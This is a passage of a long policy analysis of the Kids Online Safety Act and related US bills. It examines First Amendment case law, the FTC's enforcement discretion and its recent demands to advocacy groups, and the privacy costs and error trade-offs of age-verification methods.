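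Such remarks could matter in court. The Congressional Research Service explains that a law that draws neutral lines can still count as content-based if its purpose or justification is content-based. One senator's comment would not prove the purpose of a bill with 75 co-sponsors, but challengers could cite it alongside the list of harms.

### What the courts have held

The Supreme Court's main precedent on protecting minors from harmful media is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors, holding that the state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". It applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out games by their content. It also found California's evidence inadequate because the studies showed only a correlation between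 violent games and small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

*Brown* would be a serious obstacle if a court concluded that KOSA made platforms hide dieting videos from teenagers. The government would have to show a direct causal link between the videos and the harm, and the Cato Institute describes the causal claims about compulsive use as far from settled science. The case has much less bearing on autoplay, because California's law depended on what happened in a game, while a limit on autoplay applies whatever the video contains.

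*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) bears mainly on the recommendation feed. The Court indicated that Facebook's curated News Feed might be an expressive product, while its transmission of direct messages might not be. It left open how to treat a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own content standards. Many recommendation systems work partly this way, so the constitutional status of the feature at the centre of the KOSA dispute remains unsettled. A company might even have more protection if its staff chose which subjects to promote than if its algorithm ranked posts by watch time.

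The closest precedent for KOSA's duty of care is the litigation over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law for online services that children are likely to use. The law required companies to report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, challenged it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it pressed companies to judge and restrict lawful content on the state's behalf. The court sent most of the other provisions back to the trial court for closer analysis.

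In March 2025 the trial judge blocked the entire law, partly because its coverage depended on whether a service's content appealed to children. The Ninth Circuit has since been more cautious. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found that the coverage rule might be content-based in only some applications, and that it did not yet have enough information to hold that the unconstitutional applications outweighed the rest. The result is mixed for KOSA. A requirement to assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content is probably unconstitutional, and KOSA's duty could become such a requirement for eating disorders. But a court might not strike down the whole duty before seeing how officials enforce it.

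Two 2025 appeals court rulings on laws about addictive features are more favorable to supporters. The Eleventh Circuit found Florida's law content-neutral partly because it defined those features without reference to the type of content, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of what another California law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, covers, and rejected much of NetChoice's early challenge. However, it sided with NetChoice over a rule that would have kept minors, by default, from seeing the number of "likes" on posts. The court treated that rule as a restriction on content. A like count gives readers information, even though it looks like a design feature.

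KOSA departs from these laws by defining its duty in terms of harms. A Florida-style list of features does not mention eating disorders or harassment, so a judge can assess it without asking what the children saw. KOSA's list of features is similarly neutral, but some of the harms that define its duty are hard to discuss without discussing content.

The bill's coverage could also raise First Amendment problems, whatever the duty itself requires. The Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to an Ohio law covering sites that children would reasonably be expected to use, because deciding which sites qualified meant looking at their content. KOSA's coverage of services "reasonably likely to be used" by a minor is very similar. Its exemption for news and sports sites also resembles the exemptions that led a trial court to treat Virginia's law as content-based. The Congressional Research Service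 notes that commentators expect First Amendment challenges to the coverage definitions in both the Senate and House bills.

Under current rulings, KOSA's duty of care would probably survive as applied to features such as autoplay, but it would be at serious risk of being held unconstitutional if officials used it to fault a platform for recommending lawful posts. The outcome depends largely on whether judges review those applications one at a time or decide that the bill's definition of which platforms it covers subjects the whole bill to strict scrutiny.

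### The House text

The House tried to avoid this dispute by dropping the duty of care. The KIDS Act would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a shorter list of harms. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's comparison of the bill the House passed in June with the Senate bill as amended in August.

| | Senate KOSA | KIDS Act |
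|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in creating and implementing design features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures, suited to the platform's size and complexity |
| Mental health and compulsive usage | Included | Not included |
| Violence | Included, along with severe online harassment | Severe threats of physical violence |
| Sexual exploitation; drugs, alcohol and gambling | Included | Included |
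| Financial harm | From unfair or deceptive practices | From deceptive practices |
| Services covered | Social platforms, games, messaging and video streaming | Platforms mainly for sharing users' content that also meet four other tests |

The shorter list removes the critics' best examples. This provision would not require a platform to prevent eating disorders, so the platform would have much less reason to close a recovery forum. The remaining harms mostly involve crimes or fraud. Senator Marsha Blackburn thought the House had given up too much and called its text "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Her office had already criticised a House draft in December 2025 for removing the duty, in *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025).

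The House text, however, is weaker than the Senate's in one respect. The Senate duty applies to design features, while the House obligation applies to a platform's policies and practices in general, including its rules about what users may post. EFF argued in June that the bill would "require government-directed moderation policies for online speech". That fairly describes one possible reading, although the platforms would write the policies and the government would judge only whether they were reasonable.

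The wording is also vague, as the ACLU's Jenna Leventoff complained in June. For example, a platform must have reasonable policies to address the "use" of alcohol as a harm to minors. That could mean keeping alcohol sellers away from children, or hiding a 19-year-old's video of a party or a novelist's account of drinking at 16. The summary of the obligation gives platforms little help in deciding which.

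## Federal Trade Commission discretion and political pressure on platforms

Under KOSA's duty of care, a platform would have to guess what the FTC considers reasonable. Critics on the left and the right fear that officials would use the duty to pressure platforms to hide speech the governing party dislikes. They also expect most platforms to give in before any court rules.

By law, the FTC has five seats, and no party can hold more than three. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The agency's 2026 orders list only Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, so there is no Democratic commissioner to dissent.

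### How the FTC would enforce the duty

Enforcement under the Senate bill as introduced would start with guidance, though the August amendments may have changed some details. Within 18 months of enactment, the FTC would have to publish examples of design features that prolong minors' use, describe best practices for protecting minors, and explain when it would conclude that a platform should have known a user was a minor. The bill would also require some examples of conduct that does not encourage compulsive usage, but it would not otherwise require the FTC to say how much care is enough.

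The guidance would not bind platforms or the FTC. To sue a platform, the FTC would have to allege a breach of the act itself, not merely of the guidance. A platform that followed the guidance would still have no guaranteed defence, and new commissioners could rewrite it.

If the FTC suspects that a video app's recommendations contribute to eating disorders, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, for records of how the app ranks videos and what it showed to teenagers. The company can ask the FTC to withdraw the demand, but the commissioners themselves decide that request. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

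If the commissioners conclude that the app broke the law, they can bring a complaint. The FTC usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can when a company knowingly breaks an FTC rule. KOSA would treat a breach of the duty as a breach of such a rule. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 affected children as a separate violation, the app could face more than $500 million in penalties, though a judge could set a much lower figure.

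Most companies in this position settle. A settlement can require a company to change its product, pay for outside audits and report to the FTC for up to 20 years. Judges who approve these settlements rarely examine whether the FTC read the law correctly. What "reasonable care" means in practice could therefore be determined mostly by settlements that no court has tested.

### State attorneys general

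Under the introduced bill, state attorneys general could not enforce the duty of care or use a breach of it as the basis for a suit under state law. They could sue for court orders and compensation for residents over violations of the bill's other main requirements, which cover default safeguards for minors, disclosures and audits. No state could sue a platform over a violation while the FTC was already suing over it.

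FIRE's *The Kids Online Safety Act gives government ‘dangerous powers’ over Americans’ expression*, which concerned an earlier version of the bill, warned that vague requirements would let states target platforms that host speech they want to suppress. The safeguards could allow this to some extent, since they require platforms to limit any feature that results in compulsive usage. But an attorney general would find it hard to use a rule about default settings to target posts on a particular subject.

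The House's KIDS Act gives the states more power. The Congressional Research Service explains that both the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the whole bill, including its requirement for reasonable policies on the listed harms. That requirement replaced the duty of care, and officials in every state could interpret it. Texas and California could therefore press a platform in opposite directions at the same time, even without a change of president.

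### Why platforms might act before any ruling

Answering one FTC demand can cost a large platform far more than it earns from a forum about eating disorders. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, received such a demand in May 2025. It produced more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten working sessions before the FTC withdrew the demand 11 months later, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

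Meta or Google could easily afford that, but large companies also want other things from the government, such as merger approval. If the FTC's chairman publicly complained about a type of video, a platform might decide to recommend it less without being ordered to. Lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. A vague duty makes it more effective, because the official can point to a law that the platform might be breaking.

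Platforms do not always give in. NetChoice has challenged many state laws on their behalf, and it would very likely challenge KOSA too. But those laws affect the companies' whole business, and a company has much less reason to go to court over one group's posts.

### Each administration's reading of the duty

McGarry argued in the Washington Examiner that the duty's meaning would depend on the ideology of whoever enforced it, and so would change between administrations. As an example, he wrote that people on the left consider it abuse to withhold resources for children who identify as transgender, while one right-wing organisation supported KOSA because it would keep "trans content away from children".

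Half of this example conflicts with KOSA's text. The bill mentions abuse only in the phrase "sexual exploitation and abuse", which the introduced version defines by reference to federal crimes such as sex trafficking. A Democratic FTC could not use that phrase against a platform that hid advice about gender transition.

Suicidal behaviour, another of the listed harms, would give officials more discretion. A conservative official might argue that videos about transition put vulnerable teenagers at risk. A liberal official might say the same about videos hostile to transgender people, or argue that a feed that hides supportive videos is dangerous. McGarry's argument requires only that both officials could apply the same wording.

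The bill would give officials discretion because it does not say how much a platform must do about design features and compulsive usage. Loesel mistakenly attributes this discretion to missing definitions. He says the FTC could limit politically unfavourable speech because the bill leaves the design features that cause anxiety or compulsive usage undefined, but the bill does define design features and compulsive usage.

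McGarry says Blackburn, the bill's Republican chief sponsor, described it as an attempt to prevent children from "being indoctrinated". Her remark would not bind the FTC, but it suggests that she was concerned about the ideas children encounter as well as design features such as autoplay. McGarry also cites another Republican, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who held up earlier versions and questioned whether KOSA might lead the government to censor conservative voices.

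Some Democrats fear the opposite. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said after the committee approved KOSA in August that the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). He was especially worried because of how the FTC was already behaving.

### The FTC's recent conduct

Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that major brands' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies then paused their advertising there. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, promised a year later to prosecute collusion over advertiser boycotts and cited his record of standing up to "the radical left".

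In May 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC sent Media Matters a sweeping demand that covered its budgets and all its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation (D.C. Circuit, 2025). A trial judge blocked the demand that August, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused by two votes to one to suspend that ruling.

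The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026. The case ended on 4 May with an agreement that the FTC would never send a substantially similar demand. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory". That was nearly true for the group itself, but because of the settlement, the appeals court never gave a final ruling on the injunction.

The advertising company Omnicom had a strong reason not to fight the FTC in 2025 because it wanted clearance to buy a rival, Interpublic. The FTC agreed on condition that Omnicom not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, unless a client asked it to. In April 2026 three other advertising agencies settled with the FTC. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, they may not direct spending on the basis of "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly requests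 it. NewsGuard sells ratings of how well publishers adhere to such standards.

The FTC has a serious argument, because competing agencies that jointly organise a boycott may be breaking antitrust law. But Omnicom accepted a rule about political viewpoints without any court deciding whether the FTC could have imposed it. NewsGuard has sued, and appeals judges have asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement caused the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

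McGarry's transgender example also has a close parallel in the FTC's record. In January 2026 the agency demanded documents from the Endocrine Society, a medical association. *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (Ferguson, 2026) said the purpose was to find out whether anyone had made false or unsubstantiated claims in marketing gender dysphoria treatments for minors. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) also received demands.

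On 7 May a federal judge blocked the FTC's demands to the Endocrine Society and WPATH, ruling that they were probably retaliation for the groups' speech (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups*, 2026). The judge found that the FTC had acted partly out of "hostility toward WPATH's viewpoint" (The Washington Times, 2026).

The FTC changed course but did not stop. On 17 June it sued WPATH in Texas, alleging that the group's treatment recommendations were not reliable medical guidance, according to Axios' *FTC sues medical group over trans care statements* (2026). Five days later it announced that it had withdrawn all three demands, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refocuses Investigations of Three Transgender Health Groups* (2026). The paediatricians' own suit against the FTC was still open in late July, according to the docket for *American Academy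 of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission* (Hefter, 2026).

The FTC has also claimed some authority over what AI systems tell their users. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company might be deceiving consumers if it distorted its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Ferguson said the final policy would advance President Trump's AI goals, according to the FTC's announcement (2026). The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that the proposal emphasises disclosure rather than a ban, and that policy statements are normally the least binding kind of agency guidance.

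Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They argued that applying an accuracy standard requires examining what a system said, which makes the standard content-based. They also pointed out that the proposal's examples of distortion include correcting for "historical injustices" and promoting equity, which are goals of one political side. They warned that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, likewise said every later administration would inherit the precedent.

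Not every commenter rejected the whole proposal. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) says that parts of it rest on well-established law. TechFreedom's *Why Section 230 Protects Algorithms* reports that Sayyed's colleagues at the technology policy think tank argued in a separate filing that the First Amendment bars the FTC from policing bias or accuracy in AI outputs. The comment period closed on 31 July.

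This record is strong evidence that the current FTC will stretch its general powers to reach speech its leaders oppose. It comes from one chairman, so it is weaker evidence of what a Democratic commission would do. But there is evidence about Democratic officials too. New Jersey's Democratic attorney general demanded records from First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, and the group took its challenge to the Supreme Court.

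### The viewpoint clause and the courts

KOSA's sponsors can point to the clause that bars officials from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of users' viewpoints. The clause would help a platform that the FTC had sued, but it would do much less about a critical speech or a private phone call, because neither is enforcement. It is unclear whether the clause covers a demand for documents. The First Amendment already prohibited viewpoint discrimination when the FTC sent such demands to Media Matters and WPATH.

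Judicial review has worked better. Media Matters obtained its injunction less than eight weeks after suing. A company must normally wait for the FTC to enforce a demand before challenging it, but the appeals court in Washington makes an exception for some First Amendment claims, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, adds that the Supreme Court unanimously recognised in its 2026 First Choice decision that subpoenas can themselves cause First Amendment harm.

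KOSA might weaken this protection. The appeals judges in the Media Matters case stressed that the demand did not identify any law the group might have broken. If Congress passed KOSA, a demand to a platform could cite the duty of care. The platform would then need other evidence of a political motive, and it might find none if the chairman were more discreet than Ferguson. The groups that won injunctions were also defending their own speech, whereas a platform deciding whether to keep a user's post is dealing with someone else's.

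In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they helped.

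*Vullo* plainly covers an FTC official who offers to drop an investigation if a platform removes certain videos. It probably deters explicit threats, since agency lawyers know the case. It is less useful against hints, because a court has to find that the official's words amounted to a threat. The remedy can also be weak. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the National Rifle Association's claim for damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

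A legal challenge also needs a plaintiff, but a platform that has quietly given in to pressure has little reason to sue, and its users may never learn what happened. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, largely because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removals. KOSA would make officials' responsibility even harder to prove, because a platform could say it had hidden the posts to meet its duty of care.

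## Age verification and anonymous use of the internet

Platforms can treat minors differently only if they know which users are minors. The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to check users' ages. The SCREEN and GUARD Acts, which some groups wanted to add to the package, would require the same of pornography sites and AI chatbots. A clause in KOSA disclaims any such requirement, but the bill's critics expect it to have much the same effect. They object mainly because adults might have to identify themselves before reading or posting lawful material.

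### Bills that require age checks

The App Store Accountability Act would affect the most people. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the House version by 26 to 23 in March 2026, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The text drafted for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026), would require app stores to check whether everyone who opens an account is under 13, 13 to 16, 17, or an adult, and to do the same for existing account holders within 18 months. Lee's Senate bill may differ in places.

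If a user was found to be under 18, the store would have to link the account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor could download an app or buy anything inside one. The store could use any commercially available method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy" to verify ages, and would not have to ask for government identification. Parents whose own age it had verified could vouch for their children's ages.

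Loesel complained in June that the same rule would cover apps for gambling, checking the weather and reading the Bible, and the bill indeed makes no distinction among them. He also wrote that every adult would have to prove their identity, but this is an overstatement, because the House text requires proof only of an age category. The difference may be small in practice, since several common ways of proving age also reveal a name.

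The House text would also let a developer tell the app store to bar minors from its app, and parents could not then consent to their children using it. Minors could lose access to lawful speech as a result. The developer of a small news app with few teenage readers, for example, might well bar minors to avoid the work of handling age data.

The SCREEN Act, which the House passed as part of the KIDS Act, is much narrower. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) covers only sites where sexual material harmful to minors makes up more than a third of the content. Apart from child pornography, an image or video counts as such material only if it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by the standard of what is suitable for minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. A general social network would very likely fall below the one-third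 threshold.

A covered site would have to use technology, not just a user's word, to identify users under 18 and keep them away from the sexual material. The bill does not require government identification, and the technology would only have to establish whether a user is "more likely than not" a minor, so a face scan could be enough. The Senate's separate version stalled in August. Liu reports that the Commerce Committee voted 15 to 13 on it but lacked a quorum.

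The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would apply to AI companion chatbots. Loesel says it would require every user to verify their age with information linked to their real identity, such as a government document or bank details. If so, it would restrict anonymity more than the other two bills, which permit methods that do not reveal a name.

Supporters see explicit mandates as the main attraction of a deal. After the White House published its framework in March, Schweppe wrote that his group would keep supporting the effort as long as it included the SCREEN Act, the App Store Accountability Act and some protection for children using chatbots. He cited a poll by the firm Cygnal in which 81% of voters supported the SCREEN Act and 83% supported the app store bill. The figures suggest that opposing age checks is politically risky, but they are weaker evidence of how voters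 would react if an app such as a weather app asked for proof of age.

### Whether KOSA implies age checks

Under a clause in both the Senate and House versions of KOSA, nothing in the bill requires a platform to "implement an age gating or age verification functionality", as the Congressional Research Service notes. EFF and the ACLU argue that platforms would do it anyway. Their reasoning is roughly this:

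1. KOSA gives platforms duties towards minors, such as setting stricter defaults on their accounts.
2. A platform can breach those duties without having been told a user's age, because the bill also covers users whose age the platform ought to have worked out.
3. Children lie about their age, so a platform cannot safely rely on the birth dates that users type in.
4. The platform therefore has to check, and it cannot pick out the minors without checking the adults as well.

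How much a platform should infer about a user's age depends on how the bill defines "know". The main existing law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, covers children under 13 and uses an actual knowledge test. A platform is responsible only when someone directly informs it that a user is underage, according to the Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard*. Under a similar test, a platform could accept a user's stated birth date of 1995 even if the user posts about ninth-grade homework.

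The Senate version of KOSA goes further. As introduced, it covers "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" as well as actual knowledge, and the August amendments kept that wording. The homework posts are objective circumstances, and so is an advertising profile that puts the user in a group of 14-year-olds. But the test concerns what the available evidence implies, and it does not obviously require a platform to look for more. The bill as introduced also stated that it did not require platforms to collect age data they did not already collect in the normal course of business.

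Critics reply that nobody can say in advance when circumstances imply an age. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at TechFreedom, made this point about an earlier version with the same standard. Techdirt's *Congress Pretends It’s Fixed All The Problems With KOSA; It Hasn’t* quotes his view that the original bill would in effect have made platforms verify everyone's age, and that the "fairly implied" wording was an attempt to avoid this. A platform unsure how the standard applies might check ages to be safe.

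The critics' inference probably holds for the Senate bill in a limited form. Large platforms already collect enough information to estimate many users' ages, and the bill would give them a strong reason to make those estimates. They are much less likely to demand identification from every adult, because that would drive away customers and the bill's text disclaims any such requirement.

The inference is stronger for the House version, which defines "know" as "know or should have known". In *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. A company that never checked anyone's age could struggle to show diligence, especially if its competitors did check. The House text therefore puts more pressure on platforms to establish ages than the Senate's does, although it poses less risk to lawful content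 because it has no duty of care. The Nexus of Privacy notes that the KIDS Act's provisions on games and chatbots also moved from actual knowledge to "should have known" between March and June.

Other parts of the KIDS Act give platforms little reason to check users' ages. The ban on market research involving minors applies only if a company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor or willfully disregards that fact, so a company that had no idea would not be liable. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court would probably want evidence that the company believed a user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out.

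Even under the House standard, a platform could instead treat everyone as a minor, for example by switching off autoplay for all users without asking their ages. Because platforms can change some features for everyone, EFF was wrong about those features when it argued in August that the Senate's duty of care obligations "only work if online services know which users are minors". The Congressional Research Service expects some operators to check ages and others to make changes for all users. But autoplay and personalised feeds earn platforms a lot of money, so most large companies would probably rather sort users by age than give them up.

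If the package passed with the App Store Accountability Act in it, this dispute would matter much less on phones. App stores would have to send each developer a signal giving the user's age category, and under the House text, receiving the signal counts as actual knowledge. The bill's "teenager" category ends at a user's 17th birthday, as does KOSA's definition of a minor. Social media companies could then meet KOSA's knowledge test without checking ages themselves, because the stores would have checked everyone's. The signals would not cover someone who opened the same service in a laptop's browser, so the argument about KOSA's implied mandate would continue there.

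### How companies check age

To verify their age, users usually photograph a driving licence or passport, and often take a selfie so that software can compare the two faces. Many platforms hire a verification company to handle the document and run the check, so the platform itself may receive only a yes or no.

Age estimation is less precise. Software predicts an age from a face, or a platform infers one from a user's behaviour, such as the accounts they follow and the hours they are online. A face scan need not reveal a name, and some programs run entirely on the user's phone. But if a company stores the image, someone could later match it to a person.

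An app-store signal moves the age check to Apple or Google, which verifies a user's age once and passes an age range to developers that request it. Both companies had already built tools for this before a Texas law was due to take effect in January 2026, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED* explains. After a judge blocked the law, Apple kept its age range tool available worldwide, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Federal judge halts Texas App Store age verification law*.

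Of the age-verification methods, privacy-preserving credentials reveal the least about the user. An organisation that already knows someone's date of birth, such as a bank or licensing agency, issues a digitally signed credential that the person keeps on a phone. When a site asks whether the user is at least 17, the phone sends a mathematical proof, known as a zero-knowledge proof, that a valid credential confirms it. The phone does not send the user's name, birth date or the credential itself.

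Such a credential doesn't help people without documents, because the issuer has to identify them first. A teenager can also get past the check by borrowing a parent's unlocked phone. If a badly designed system sends the same code to every site, companies can compare records and work out that one person visited them all.

| Method | What the platform learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Name and birth date, or just a pass or fail from a contractor | The contractor sees the document and usually knows which site asked for it |
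| Face estimation | An estimated age, or a pass or fail | Whoever runs the software sees the face, unless the scan stays on the phone |
| App-store signal | An age range and whether a parent has consented | The app store knows the user's age and which apps they download |
| Privacy-preserving credential | Whether the user is above a given age | The issuer knows the user's identity, but in a good design not which sites they visit |

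### How errors affect adults and minors

Errors in estimating age from a face matter most near the legal cut-off. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests this kind of software, found that the best program's estimates on visa photographs were off by about three years on average. Newer programs are probably more accurate, but an error of a year or two is still enough to confuse a 16-year-old with an 18-year-old. The software will almost never mistake a 45-year-old for a minor.

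A hypothetical platform has a million users. Of these, 150,000 (15%) are under 17, which makes them minors under KOSA, and 850,000 are older. The platform scans every user's face and asks anyone who looks too young to prove their age with a document. The error rates here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real ones would depend on the software and the users' ages.

Suppose the platform sets its cut-off at exactly 17, and the software wrongly places 5% of older users below it and 20% of minors above it. The platform would ask 42,500 older users for a document and miss 30,000 minors. If a regulator thought 30,000 was too many, the platform could require users to look at least 21. Suppose this cuts the share of missed minors to 2% but flags 25% of older users.

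| Policy | Older users asked for a document | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Must look at least 17 | 42,500 | 30,000 |
| Must look at least 21 | 212,500 | 3,000 |
| Document from everyone | 850,000 | Only those with false or borrowed documents |

Catching the extra 27,000 minors would mean asking another 170,000 older users for identification, or about six for each minor. Most of these older users would be in their late teens and early twenties. A company's choice of cut-off would therefore depend on how strictly it expected officials to apply a phrase like "should have known". It would choose the higher cut-off if it expected to be blamed for every missed minor, but if it expected some tolerance, it could avoid asking many more adults for identification.

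The burden also depends on the share of users who are minors. If only 5% of the million users were minors, the stricter policy would flag 237,500 older users to catch 49,000 minors. That is nearly five older users for every minor caught, compared with about 1.4 when minors were 15% of the total. Age checks are therefore harder to justify on a site with few minors, such as one for mortgage advice, than on a site with many, such as one for video game clips.

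Averages also hide differences between groups. EFF, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy, argues that age estimation systems fail more often for people of colour, people with disabilities, and trans and non-binary people. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of one group and 5% of another as underage, the first group would have to show documents twice as often to use the same site.

Australia offers some evidence of how many minors get around age restrictions. Since December 2025, it has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The Nexus of Privacy quotes a study in the British Medical Journal as finding that "more than 85 per cent of adolescents under 16" still used restricted platforms. This suggests the law has not kept most of them off social media. But the percentage alone does not show how much less they used it, or whether they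 had fooled an age check or never faced one. It is also weak evidence about KOSA, which would give minors less reason to cheat because it would change their settings but let them stay on the platforms.

### Anonymity and the safety of personal data

People can usually keep using a pseudonym after an age check, but the check may leave a company with a record linking the pseudonym to them. A hacker, a dishonest employee or a government agency with a subpoena could obtain that record. A teacher who writes about her school under an invented name might stop if she thought that likely, even if nobody ever looked at the record.

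The Supreme Court recognised the value of anonymous speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down Ohio's ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. The ruling supports critics of age verification but does not settle the matter, because requiring speakers to put their names on their work is a heavier burden than requiring users to show an identity document privately to a contractor.

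Age checks can harm readers as well as writers. The ACLU's Jenna Leventoff and Christopher Anders warned before the House vote that some adults could not verify their ages because they lacked valid identification or digital skills. Others, they wrote, might avoid lawful material for fear that a breach would expose their browsing history. Their comments appear in an August article by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Platforms can reduce the first problem by offering several ways to verify age, but the fear of exposure is harder to address because users have to trust a company they may never have heard of.

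That distrust is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained government ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that had used them to review appeals about users' ages. The adults whom the software wrongly flagged in the worked example above would face the same risk, because they too would have to send a document to correct a mistake.

Verification companies may also share data on purpose. The blog The Nexus of Privacy cites *Papers, Please*, a study of age checks on the web. The study found that on sites using the verification company Yoti, some technical data about a visitor's connection and browser might go to credit card companies and location services, and identity information might go to a data broker or another verifier. According to the blog, companies such as the payment firm Stripe received enough data to learn the names of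 people visiting particular sites.

This is serious evidence that a site's promise to learn only a user's age does not bind everyone else involved, but it does not prove the blog's claim that verification companies share "whatever data they want" with hundreds of companies and agencies. The blog also reports that Persona, another verification company, accidentally exposed source code containing up to 269 checks, including comparisons of faces with watchlists. Persona would not necessarily run all of them on someone who only needed to prove their age.

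Supporters answer that the bills restrict what companies may do with the data. The SCREEN Act would bar sites and their contractors from keeping, sharing or using age-check data beyond what the check strictly requires. The House version of the App Store Accountability Act would similarly limit collection and storage, and would require industry-standard encryption. These clauses are better than letting each company set its own rules, and they would give the FTC grounds to act against much of the sharing that *Papers, Please* describes.

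The app store bill has a significant gap because it lets stores keep whatever is strictly necessary to "maintain compliance records". A company that expected the FTC to ask how it had verified a user would want proof, and the most convincing proof might be the document the user submitted. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to delete documents and keep only the result of the check. Documents could still be stolen before they were deleted, so the only complete protection is a method that never collects them.

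### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

Supporters of age verification often point out that people already show identification to buy alcohol or enter a casino. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. It voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

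The Court had twice ruled against Congress on similar questions. In 1997 it struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online. It later ruled against the Child Online Protection Act because filtering software on home computers appeared to restrict less speech. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court applied strict scrutiny both times. Both laws banned the material itself but let publishers raise age verification as a defence. The Court later concluded that the laws had effectively banned adults from seeing speech they had a right to see.

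Under Texas's law, by contrast, a publisher was liable only for failing to verify ages, so an adult could see everything after passing a check. The majority also reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that a state's power to keep it from them includes the power to require proof of age. It treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law survived that test partly because it relied on established methods that other age-restricted services already used. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to this material and the law singled it out for its content.

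The SCREEN Act uses the same one-third threshold as the Texas law upheld in *Paxton* and a very similar definition of material harmful to minors, so it would very probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Its critics can still argue that it is bad policy.

The ruling is much harder to extend to social media or app stores. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Carding the Internet Still Isn’t Constitutional* argues that the Court used the easier test only because "speech that is obscene to minors is unprotected". This is the better reading. A shop can ask a 15-year-old her age before selling her pornography because she has no right to buy it. A state cannot use that reasoning to demand proof of age before she watches cooking videos or reads the news, which she has a right to do.

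Most trial judges have agreed and blocked laws restricting minors' access to social media. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let a Mississippi law of this kind take effect during an appeal, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was likely unconstitutional. He noted that seven other trial courts had blocked similar laws.

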